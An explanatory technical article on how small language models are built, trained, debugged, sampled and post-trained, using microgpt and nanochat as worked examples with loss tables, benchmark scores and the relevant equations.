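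*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, which found that changing how numbers are split changed accuracy on arithmetic by about 20%. Meister also trained models with different tokenizers on the same documents and found that how the tokenizers handled digits correlated with task scores. Aligned digits make arithmetic easier to learn, but multiplication remains difficult even with one token per digit.

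### The cost to other languages

A tokenizer learns merges only for sequences that are frequent in its own training text. burtenshaw trained the nanochat tokenizer on about 2 billion characters of mostly English web text and compared it with GPT-4's:

| Sample | Tokens, nanochat tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English news | 375 | 387 |
| Science | 228 | 249 |
| Mathematics | 966 | 832 |
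| Code | 492 | 309 |
| Korean | 712 | 364 |

The nanochat tokenizer does slightly better than GPT-4's on English prose, but it needs almost twice as many tokens for Korean. A Korean syllable takes three bytes, and the average token in this sample covers only 1.25, so few of the tokenizer's merges apply to Korean. GPT-4's vocabulary is also about 50% larger, which accounts for some of the difference.

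Tokenizers have become fairer across languages. *TokLens* (Chiu) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while the ratio is below four for Qwen2.5's and Gemma-2's. The figure of 56 may exaggerate the gap, because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the result depends on how one counts them.

People who use a language with more tokens per word pay more and wait longer for the same text. *The Token Tax* (2025) calculates that doubling the number of tokens doubles both the price and the delay, and quadruples the cost of training a model, from $105 million to $420 million for Llama-3.1 405B. The training estimate is too high in most cases, because only the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers grow with the square of the length. By the compute rule, training on twice as many tokens costs about twice as much unless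 the passages are very long.

### Models without a tokenizer

A model that reads bytes receives every letter and digit separately. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and the byte-level model was among the least affected by typing errors and similar noise. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model saw about 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer saw 471. Giving the models the same amount of text would have meant training the byte-level model for far more steps.

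It is also possible to convert an existing model. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, left the rest of the network as it was, and continued training for about 1,430 GPU hours. These are some of the results when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| English letter and word tasks (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
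| Replacing a letter in an English word | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Finding a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Counting the strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Chinese school and professional exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |

The losses involve knowledge that the original had attached to whole characters. The byte version receives each Chinese character as three bytes and has to relearn how the character sounds. Counting also remained weak. On Chinese tasks that involve counting, finding positions or reversing text, the original scored between 6% and 23%, and the byte version between 25% and 37%. Receiving the letters separately removes the first of the three hidden operations in the "strawberry" question, but the model still has to find the matching letters and add them up.

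When both versions could reason before answering, the byte version lost most of its advantage on CUTE, scoring 91.2% compared with 89.4% for the original. The byte version also writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed, since each step takes as long as before but produces less text. *Bolmo* (2025), another project that converts existing models, reaches practical speeds by grouping the bytes into larger patches before the main network processes them.

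*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses an ordinary transformer on bytes, without grouping them into patches. The longer sequences require about four times as many steps for the same text, and the paper finds that this extra computation can improve the model. The network also learns to form its own word-like units from the bytes.

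## Building the network and training it to predict the next token

Karpathy's microgpt uses characters as tokens. Its 27 tokens are the 26 letters and one marker for both the start and the end of a name. For "emma", the model has to predict "e" after the marker, "m" after "e", "m" after "em", "a" after "emm", and the marker again after "emma".

Karpathy suggests building the script in six versions, starting with a table of letter pairs and adding one component at a time until it is a transformer.

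### From a table to a network

The first version is Swift's paper grid with letters instead of words. The interactive guide to the script, MicroGPT Visualized, gives an example in *Training*: the name "ava" adds 1 to each of four cells (start–a, a–v, v–a and a–end). Dividing a cell's count by its row's total gives a probability.

In *makemore*, Saha built such a table from the same list of 32,033 names and got a loss of 2.45. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so e^(−loss) is a typical probability per token. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens gives a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, and a loss of ln 27 ≈ 3.30. The table's loss of 2.45 corresponds to a probability of 8.6%.

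The table uses only one preceding letter. A table that used three would need 27³ = 19,683 rows and about 530,000 cells. The list contains only about 228,000 letters and end markers, so most of the cells would stay empty.

The second version replaces the table with a small MLP. It looks up the current token's embedding, a row of 16 numbers in a table E, and multiplies it by two matrices, A and B:

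x = E[token]

h = max(0, Ax)

z = Bh

The max sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, the two matrices would do no more than a single one could. The result z has one score for each of the 27 tokens, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a name with n predictions, the loss is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token that came next)

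Training needs the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The program then moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction:

parameter ← parameter − learning rate × gradient

Saha shows that the gradient for each token's score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Before training, each p is about 0.04, so an update raises the right token's score much more than it lowers each of the others. These changes get smaller as the prediction improves.

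This network still uses only one preceding letter, so it cannot do better than the table. When Saha trained a one-matrix network, its loss was 2.4576, almost the same as the table's 2.4543. But the method still works with more context. Saha's MLP, which used three preceding letters and had about 12,000 parameters, reached a loss of 2.10 on names held back from training. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct letter.

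Someone still has to derive the gradient of every parameter, and do it again whenever the network changes. The third version automates this by recording every addition and multiplication it performs, along with how much the result changes with each input. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying these rates along every path to a parameter.

Karpathy's example is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. A small increase in a raises a × b by three times as much and the second term by the same amount, so the gradient for a is 3 + 1 = 4. According to MicroGPT Visualized's *The New Training Loop*, one line of code now replaces a 40-line function. The program adds up gradient contributions from different paths, so it has to reset the gradients to zero after each update. Otherwise, the gradients from one name will carry over to the next.

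### Attention

In the first three versions, the prediction after "m" is the same wherever the "m" appears, as MicroGPT Visualized's *What Changes* points out. The fourth version uses attention to bring in information from the earlier letters. It also adds a second embedding for the token's position, because attention alone takes no account of order:

x = E[token] + P[position]

The program rescales x so that its numbers have a typical size of 1, a step called *normalisation*. Three matrices then produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*:

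q = Qx, k = Kx, v = Vx

To find out how much each token so far should contribute, the program compares the current token's query with that token's key. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in the query. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

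output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the length of the query vector. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token.

Suppose the model has reached the second "m" in "emma", and its query there is (2, 0, 1, 0). There are four entries, so √d is 2. With invented keys and values, the calculation goes like this:

| Token | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
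|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| e | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| First m | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Second m | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The output is (0.61, 0.31, 0.08, 1.30), and most of it comes from the "e". After "tomm", the same calculation would give a different output, so the model can make a different prediction. Training determines which letters match by adjusting Q, K and V along with the model's other parameters.

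The program multiplies the output by another matrix, O, and adds the result to x instead of replacing it. This addition is a *residual connection*. The MLP comes next and has one too, and a final matrix U produces the 27 scores:

x ← x + O × output

x ← x + B max(0, Ax)

z = Ux

The program also normalises x before the attention step and again before the MLP.

The fifth version splits each query, key and value into four groups of four numbers. Each group is an attention head with its own weights, so one head can draw mainly on the last vowel while another draws on the start of the name. This adds no parameters, and in MicroGPT Visualized's *Training and Results* it hardly changes the loss. Tag1, a company that built a language model in Rust and trained it on Shakespeare, found in a bigger test that eight small heads did far better than one large head with the same number of parameters, but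 it gives no figures.

The fifth version can also stack several layers, though microgpt uses only one. That completes the network:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (E) | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings (P) | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Output scores (U) | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Attention (Q, K, V, O) | 4 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| MLP (A, B) | 2 × 64 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

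### Adam, and the finished model

The sixth version changes only the training. With plain gradient descent, a parameter with a gradient a thousand times smaller than another's moves a thousand times less. *Adam*, the method microgpt uses instead, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g². At step t, the update is

m ← 0.85m + 0.15g

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g²

m̂ = m / (1 − 0.85ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − 0.99ᵗ)

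parameter ← parameter − learning rate × m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

The third line corrects for the averages starting at zero. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls steadily towards zero over the 1,000 steps.

If g is 0.5 at the first step, m is 0.075 and v is 0.0025. The correction makes them 0.5 and 0.25, and 0.5 divided by √0.25 is 1, so the parameter moves by 0.01. It would also move by 0.01 if g were 0.0005. In later steps, a parameter keeps moving at about this rate if its gradients stay similar. It hardly moves if they keep changing sign, because positive and negative gradients cancel out in m but not in v. MicroGPT Visualized shows the loss falling faster and ending lower with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

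In Karpathy's run, the loss was 3.37 at the first step, close to ln 27, because a network with small random parameters gives each of the 27 tokens roughly the same probability. The loss fell to about 2.37, which means the model typically gave the correct next letter a probability of 9.3%, about the same as guessing among 11 equally likely letters. The trained model generated names such as "kamon", "karai", "vialan" and "keylen", as well as the real names "anna" and "lara".

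The result is only slightly better than the 8.6% of the letter-pair table, which has no attention or MLP. But microgpt trains on just 1,000 of the names, once each, while Saha's table used the full list. Each loss microgpt prints also comes from a single name, so it jumps around from step to step. We therefore can't tell from this figure or the generated names how much attention helped.

### What each part contributes

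A larger build gives a better idea. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, built GPT-2 small from study notes and trained a new version after adding each part. The first version had only token embeddings and an output matrix, so it worked like a letter-pair table for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Random guessing among that many tokens gives a loss of 10.82. These are the losses near the end of short runs on 92 million tokens:

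| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings and output matrix | 5.909 |
| + normalisation before the output | 5.734 |
| + one attention head, no residual connection | 5.934 |
| + residual connection | 5.553 |
| + position embeddings | 5.354 |
| + several heads | 5.336 |
| + MLP | 5.295 |
| Twelve layers, no normalisation inside them | 10.75 |
| Twelve layers, normalisation inside them | 5.311 |

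Attention made the model worse until Thomas added the residual connection. Without it, the attention output replaced the current token's embedding, so a single head had to both preserve the current token and gather information from earlier ones. Thomas attributes the improvement to the connection keeping the original information available. This fits the result better than the usual explanation, that residual connections help gradients reach the early layers of a deep network. Gradient flow cannot be the main reason here because the network had only one layer.

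The gains from several heads and from the MLP are small enough to be chance, as Thomas says, and twelve layers did no better than one. But in much longer runs, on 3.26 billion tokens, the one-layer network reached a loss of 4.165 and the twelve-layer network reached 3.399, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 1.6% to 3.3%. The twelve-layer network also had normalisation inside its layers, but it could not have trained without it. A short run can therefore make an important part look useless, which is a risk in any small experiment that removes parts to see what they do.

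### Signs that something is wrong

The easiest thing to check is the first loss, which should be close to ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. In *Tiny LLM Dev Log* (Meyer, 2026), a network with 10.8 million parameters and a vocabulary of 65 characters started at 4.19, close to ln 65, which is 4.17. One of Saha's networks started at about 27 instead of 3.3 because the random parameters in its last layer were too large. Before any training, it gave nearly all the probability to one letter, usually the wrong one. Making those parameters a hundred times smaller reduced the first loss to 3.32. A small excess is harmless. Thomas's first version with normalisation had a loss of 11.29 after one step, but it went on to perform better than the previous version.

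A loss that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it looks like success. It usually means the model has access to the token it is supposed to predict. The simplest way to cause this is to forget to shift the text by one position, which makes the current token the target instead of the next one. Thomas trained a model this way on purpose to test the training code, and the model learned to copy its input.

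A more common case involves attention. microgpt handles one token at a time, so the keys of later tokens don't exist yet when it makes a prediction. Faster programs process the whole passage at once and need a *causal mask* to exclude later tokens. The mask sets their scores to minus infinity, because a score of zero would still give them some weight (exp(0) is 1). In Lynx Cortex, a set of teaching exercises, students leave out the mask and see that the training loss is lower than the model could reach by predicting from earlier tokens alone. The generated text is poor, because the model has no later tokens to copy from when it generates.

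A direct test is to change one token and check that no earlier prediction changes. Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes how a similar test exposed a method used in Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in 2026. The method fitted part of the model to the tokens it was about to be scored on. Changing one of those tokens altered predictions at other positions, which the rules forbade.

Leaks also occur in professional work. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, which replaces an MLP with several and sends each token through only some of them. In one variant, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from a chunk of text, so whether it takes an early token depends partly on later ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model of this kind dropped abnormally when the chunks were 512 tokens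 long rather than 2,048 or 8,192. Shuffling the tokens removed the drop, which is good evidence of a leak.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) gives a possible explanation for why small chunks are worse. Later tokens affect only the cut-off score for being chosen, which a computer stores in a fixed number of bits. The leak can't exceed that number of bits, so it becomes negligible per token when spread over a large enough batch.

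### Overfitting

A model can also have access to nothing it shouldn't and still get a misleadingly low training loss, by memorising its text. Builders therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it separately, as the *validation loss*. Meyer trained the network on about a million characters of Shakespeare and held back another 110,000:

| Step | Training loss | Validation loss |
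|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| 3,000 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 | 1.54 |

By step 5,000, the network had processed the equivalent of about 80 passes through the training set. It gave the correct next character a typical probability of 41% in the text it had trained on, but only 21% in new text. The simplest remedy is to keep the version from step 3,000, though training on more text would be better.

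Another remedy is *dropout*, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Meyer credits stronger dropout with delaying overfitting from step 1,500 to step 2,500 in a later version of the network. But dropout made Thomas's model worse, raising its loss on held-back text from 3.420 to 3.477. The results are compatible because Thomas's model processed each passage only once and had little chance to memorise anything.

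Severe overfitting can point to a bug in the program that loads the text. Tag1's 3.7-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 6.2, much worse than the 4.7 of a 1.2-million-parameter model. The team spent two days checking the network and rewrote the gradient code. The training loss, which had fallen almost to zero, then led them to a forgotten limit that had restricted training to 9% of the text.

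### Divergence and faults outside training

Sometimes the loss falls at first and then shoots up, which is called *divergence*. This happened to Thomas's twelve-layer network when it had no internal normalisation. Its loss dropped, rose again and settled at 10.75, hardly better than random guessing. Adding the normalisation stopped the divergence.

Meyer had a worse case with a 30-million-parameter network, whose validation loss rose from 8.84 at step 500 to 11.79 at step 1,000, above the 10.82 expected from random guessing. A model can do worse than guessing if it gives the correct tokens very low probability. Meyer blames 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent very large numbers, and suggests that it corrupted the parameters with undefined values. But undefined parameters would have made the loss undefined too, instead of 11.79. Meyer's fix also lowered the learning rate and increased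 dropout, so any of the three changes might have helped.

The loss can't reveal a fault in the code that generates text. One of Meyer's networks had a good validation loss but produced strings like "ounounounounoun". Meyer first blamed overfitting, then found that the generating code treated every new token as if it were at the first position. Once the code was fixed, an existing version of the network produced recognisable Shakespeare without further training.

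### Whether the rest is "just efficiency"

Some of what production models add fits Karpathy's claim exactly. They use GPUs to do the same arithmetic on millions of numbers at once, and they process many passages in each training step.

By the compute rule, microgpt performs about 180 million operations in its one-minute run, or 3 million per second. At that rate, the 2024 rebuild of GPT-2 small would have taken around 80,000 years instead of 45 minutes.

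Other additions change the network itself, and Meyer tested three of them one at a time. The first was the simpler kind of normalisation that microgpt already uses, known as RMSNorm, which made almost no difference. The second was a *gated MLP*, which multiplies two sets of numbers together so that one controls how much of the other passes through. The third was *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. These are the validation losses for the last two:

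| Step | Original | Gated MLP | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.53 |
| 1,500 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| 2,000 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

Both changes made learning faster, but by step 2,000 the differences had nearly vanished. This supports Karpathy's view, since the older design did almost as well with more training. Meyer expects the newer parts to stay ahead on larger data sets, but a million characters of Shakespeare is too little text to test that.

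Some of microgpt's omissions also turn out not to matter. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) lists its simplifications compared with GPT-2, including the lack of *biases*, constants that a network adds after multiplying by a matrix. Thomas left one set of biases out of a model by mistake and later retrained it with them. The training loss was 3.399 without them and 3.398 with them.

The Parameter Golf contest shows how much better design can improve a model when size and time are fixed. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s, and their code and compressed model had to fit into 16 megabytes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) counts 2,037 submissions. According to bluequbits' *Chasing 1.18 BPB* (2026), the best score at the end of April was 1.1194 bits per byte, compared with 1.2244 for the starting model. Some of this improvement of about 9% came from better compression.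 OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that designs other than transformers were sometimes competitive, so microgpt's algorithm is probably not the only one that would work.

A few additions give a model abilities that microgpt would lack even if it ran faster. Microgpt's position table has 16 rows, so it cannot process a 17th token. A bigger table would raise the limit. RoPE can compute a rotation for any position, but a model may still do badly at lengths it never trained on.

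The claim is weakest for the training text, which is on Karpathy's own list of additions. Training on web pages instead of names changes what a model can learn, however efficient the program is. Even models with the same design and similar losses can differ in ability. Thomas's best model had a loss of 3.419 on text that Thomas had held back, better than the 3.500 of OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. But after both models had trained on example instructions, GPT-5.5 scored the answers from OpenAI's model at 26.7 out of 100 and those from Thomas's at 19.3. Chance may account for part of this gap, because two of Thomas's models with nearly identical losses scored 19.3 and 14.7. However, OpenAI's model had also done better in Thomas's earlier tests. The difference in the two models' training text is a plausible cause, but Thomas did not test it.

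Post-training doesn't fit the claim completely either. Training a model to imitate example conversations uses microgpt's loss unchanged, with conversations in place of names. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written, which Karpathy counts as more training on documents. But microgpt's loss trains the model to imitate every document, while reinforcement learning needs a score from outside the text to determine which answers become more likely.

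## Generating text and turning the predictor into an assistant

A trained model's output depends on the scores it gives each possible next token and on the settings of the program that samples from those scores. Post-training changes the scores. With the wrong settings, even a good model can repeat the same sentence until the program stops it.

### Temperature and top-k sampling

The program divides each score by the temperature T before applying softmax:

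pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, but the ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so programs always choose the top token when the temperature is set to 0. This is called *greedy decoding*. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* calls temperature a variance setting, rather than a creativity setting as it is often called, because unexpected tokens aren't necessarily more creative.

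How much temperature matters depends on how the model spreads probability across tokens. In the chapter *Generating text* of Eric Silberstein's online book about building nanochat, a 20-layer model gave "Paris" a probability of 98% after "The capital of France is", so it would nearly always choose that word at any ordinary temperature. After "The capital of France is also", the probability was spread over several tokens. After "The capital of France is also the", the model gave "country" a probability of 21%, which is reasonable because the most likely token after "country" was "'s".

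In the "Paris" example, the top five tokens shared about 99% of the probability, and the other 65,531 shared the rest. Even if unsuitable tokens had only a 1% chance of being drawn at each step, a 200-token reply would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Many programs therefore use *top-k sampling*, which draws only from the k tokens with the highest scores. jkminder's notes to the published nanochat model *pretraining-priors-d26-sft* list the chat program's defaults as a temperature of 0.6 and the top 50 tokens.

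### Why models get stuck in loops

Low temperatures avoid unsuitable tokens but make loops more common. Once a loop has started, each repetition makes it harder to leave. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a text that kept repeating "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The probability of each next word in the sentence quickly rose to near certainty. The prediction is reasonable because a text that has repeated a sentence five times will probably repeat it again.

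*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) examines how loops start, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The researchers counted an answer as a loop if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Most models looped more often on harder problems.

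OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to imitate the answers of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would not loop more often than the teacher, so most of its loops must come from errors in learning.

To see how such errors cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a path-finding task. The path leads from a starting point to a junction with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. At the junction, the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and return to the start the other 30%.

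The network has trouble learning which branch is correct. If it can't tell the five apart, the best it can do is split the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Going back is the same move in every example, so its probability stays at 30%, making it the most likely single choice. With greedy decoding, the model goes back every time, although its training examples usually went forward. At higher temperatures it tries the branches, but its accuracy is close to chance.

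Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. Small errors may make a model more likely to choose one of several equally good steps, and it tends to choose the same one in similar situations. OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about divisibility by 22, where it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Raising the temperature reduces both kinds of loop but doesn't correct the errors that cause them. At temperatures high enough to prevent most loops, the student models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

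A program can also use a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens or phrases that have already appeared. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a test on eight models writing very long texts at temperature 1. A penalty called DRY cut the share of texts with loops from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but the texts got no better. Strong penalties can also damage ordinary phrases. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a case in which "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal wording.

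An older explanation for loops is repetition in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts with different amounts of repetition. The models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. When the researchers limited how much the models attended to repeated words during training, repetition fell. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) mentions attention heads that copy earlier text and MLP neurons linked to repetition.

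Vera Zúñiga's own study compared 17 published models. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, with only the latest two tokens as context. Of the 96 starts, 43% ended with one token repeating forever in Pythia-160M, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, although the two models are similar in size and trained on the same text. Training text and model size therefore don't fully determine this kind of repetition. But the test is very different from ordinary use, and adding nine tokens of prompt can change the result completely. The study doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' experiment, which changed the training text and measured the effect.

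### How a model's errors build up

A mistake in the output becomes part of the text that the model continues. Even if each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a model would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The chance of an error can also grow, because a model makes more errors when its earlier errors are in the context, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that pretraining rewards consistency, since a page with several wrong sums is more likely than most to contain another.

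In that study, models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. Removing older turns from the context improved their accuracy, which is good evidence that the earlier text was part of the problem. Removing turns works only if the task doesn't depend on them. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

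### From base model to assistant in nanochat

The October 2025 version of nanochat turned its base model into an assistant in three stages. Before these stages, the model needed a way to tell the speakers apart. Of the nine special tokens nanochat reserves, four mark the beginning and end of the user's and the assistant's turns. One marks the start of a document, and the other four enclose calculations and their results.

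*Act I*, a walkthrough of the code, points out that the model can't create these tokens, so the scripts have to insert them into the training text. Users can't produce them by typing either. In *Mid-training*, Silberstein shows that the tokenizer splits the written form of one marker into seven ordinary tokens. During a chat, the program keeps a transcript, which is the model's only memory of the conversation. The program adds the user's message and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text. When the model produces the marker that closes the turn, the program stops and waits for the user.

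**Mid-training** continued pretraining on conversations. Willison lists 568,000 examples: about 460,000 chats from a collection called SmolTalk; 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training material for MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects; and 8,000 school math problems from GSM8K. Larger models wrote most of the SmolTalk chats, which helps explain why a home-built assistant sounds like ChatGPT.

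**Supervised fine-tuning** used another 21,400 examples and counted only the assistant's tokens towards the loss. Silberstein's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the example of a 48-token multiple-choice question. Predicting the user's wording counted as much as predicting the answer in mid-training, but fine-tuning counted only the answer letter and the marker after it. The results of calculations were also excluded from the loss, because a separate calculator supplies them.

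**Reinforcement learning** used the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer got a reward of 1 if the final number was correct and 0 if it was not. The script then compared each reward with the average for the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward

loss = −average of (advantage × ln p(token))

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Karpathy's notes in *chat_rl.py* describe the method as a much simpler version of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For example, the simpler version has no penalty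 for moving away from the starting model.

### What the scores show

*nanochat* lists these scores for the $100 model:

| Test | Mid-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 31.1% | 31.5% | – | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 35.6% | 38.8% | – | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 28.8% | 28.1% | – | 25% |
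| HumanEval (programming) | 6.7% | 8.5% | – | 0% |

The GSM8K score tripled but stayed low, rising from 33 correct answers to 100 out of 1,319. The MMLU score changed so little that chance could easily explain it. This suggests that a few thousand examples can improve a skill the model has begun to learn, while most of its knowledge has to come from pretraining. But the comparison favours mathematics, because the fine-tuning examples included GSM8K problems but no MMLU questions. The table also has no MMLU score after reinforcement learning.

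jkminder, in *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*, provides the missing comparison for a nanochat model with 973 million parameters. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised its score from 1.7% to 16.8%, while its MMLU score slipped from 37.6% to 36.6%. HumanEval fell from 10 correct programs to 5 out of 164. These losses may be chance, since jkminder trained this version only once, but there was clearly no general improvement.

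Even the improvement in mathematics was narrow. When asked for 23 plus 58, the model answered 58. When jkminder wrote the question with a plus sign, the model stopped after the equals sign. The GSM8K examples usually call a calculator at that point, so the model may have learned to set up a sum and leave the arithmetic to a tool. In the notes on the fine-tuned version, jkminder says the published model can't run such calls.

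Scores on chat tests also depend on whether a model was trained on the chat format. In this format, jkminder's base model scored 23.0% on MMLU, slightly below chance, and the fine-tuned version scored 37.2%. The base model had not been trained on the markers that identify each speaker, so its low score doesn't mean it had learned nothing. jkminder attributes most of the gain to learning the format and some of it to knowledge from the MMLU training questions.

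*nanochat* has since removed mid-training from its pipeline, according to an update dated January 31, 2026. jkminder's August 2026 model went straight from pretraining to fine-tuning on about 790,000 conversations, including three passes through the MMLU training questions and four through GSM8K. Reinforcement learning remained simple. In March, Wang (2026) described it as plain REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of its kind.

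### Three replies from a home-built assistant

Silberstein trained a larger nanochat model, with 1.9 billion parameters, and published its first conversations in *Hello model!*. Three of its replies show how closely an assistant's behaviour can depend on its training examples.

The model replied to "hello" that it was nanochat, built by "King Andrej Karpathy" in 2025 for about $800. Silberstein had trained this copy, but the mid-training data included about a thousand conversations in which the assistant named Karpathy as its maker, with the same title and price. The model cannot look up who ran the training script. An assistant's answer about its maker comes from its training or its prompt, so it can be out of date even when it is fluent and consistent.

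Later in the same chat, after questions about Paris and its food, Silberstein asked how many items five croissants and two macarons make. The model correctly added them to get 7, then continued with "7 items / 5 croissants + 2 macarons = 3.4 items". The second calculation is pointless, but its arithmetic is correct, since 7/5 + 2 is 3.4.

GSM8K problems usually take several steps, so the model may have learned to continue after the first sum even when that sum is the answer. Silberstein suggests that the model might have done better on the croissant question at the start of a chat, where word problems appear in the training examples. In a new chat, the model solved a two-step problem about people's ages. But that was a different question, and Silberstein tried each only once. Asking the croissant question many times, both at the start of a chat and later in one, would test the idea.

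In another chat, the model recommended pizza toppings and described samgyeopsal, which is pork belly, as a barbecue sauce. Silberstein asked, "Are you sure?" The model replied that it was glad it could provide more information and offered further help. Silberstein then asked whether it was sure about that information, and it gave exactly the same reply.

The reply would have suited a user who had just said thank you. In everyday chats, a short message after a long answer is often thanks, so the training examples probably contain many chats that end this way and few in which the assistant reconsiders a claim. By the second question, the transcript also contained the first stock reply, which made a repetition more likely. Some of nanochat's letter-counting examples include a double-check, but the model had learned to double-check as part of that task.

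### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at problems it already solves sometimes, or enable it to solve new ones. Researchers try to distinguish these effects with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k for large k should not.

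In *Reinforcement learning*, Silberstein reports both measures on 400 test problems. After 360 steps, pass@1 had risen from 6.75% to 19.5%, and pass@8 from 27.5% to about 39%. Eight attempts are too few to show that the model learned to solve new kinds of problems. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight, and raising the 2% to 10% increases that chance to 57%. Both measures then declined, so Silberstein kept the version from step 360. Its final score is slightly inflated because the problems used to choose the version came from the same test.

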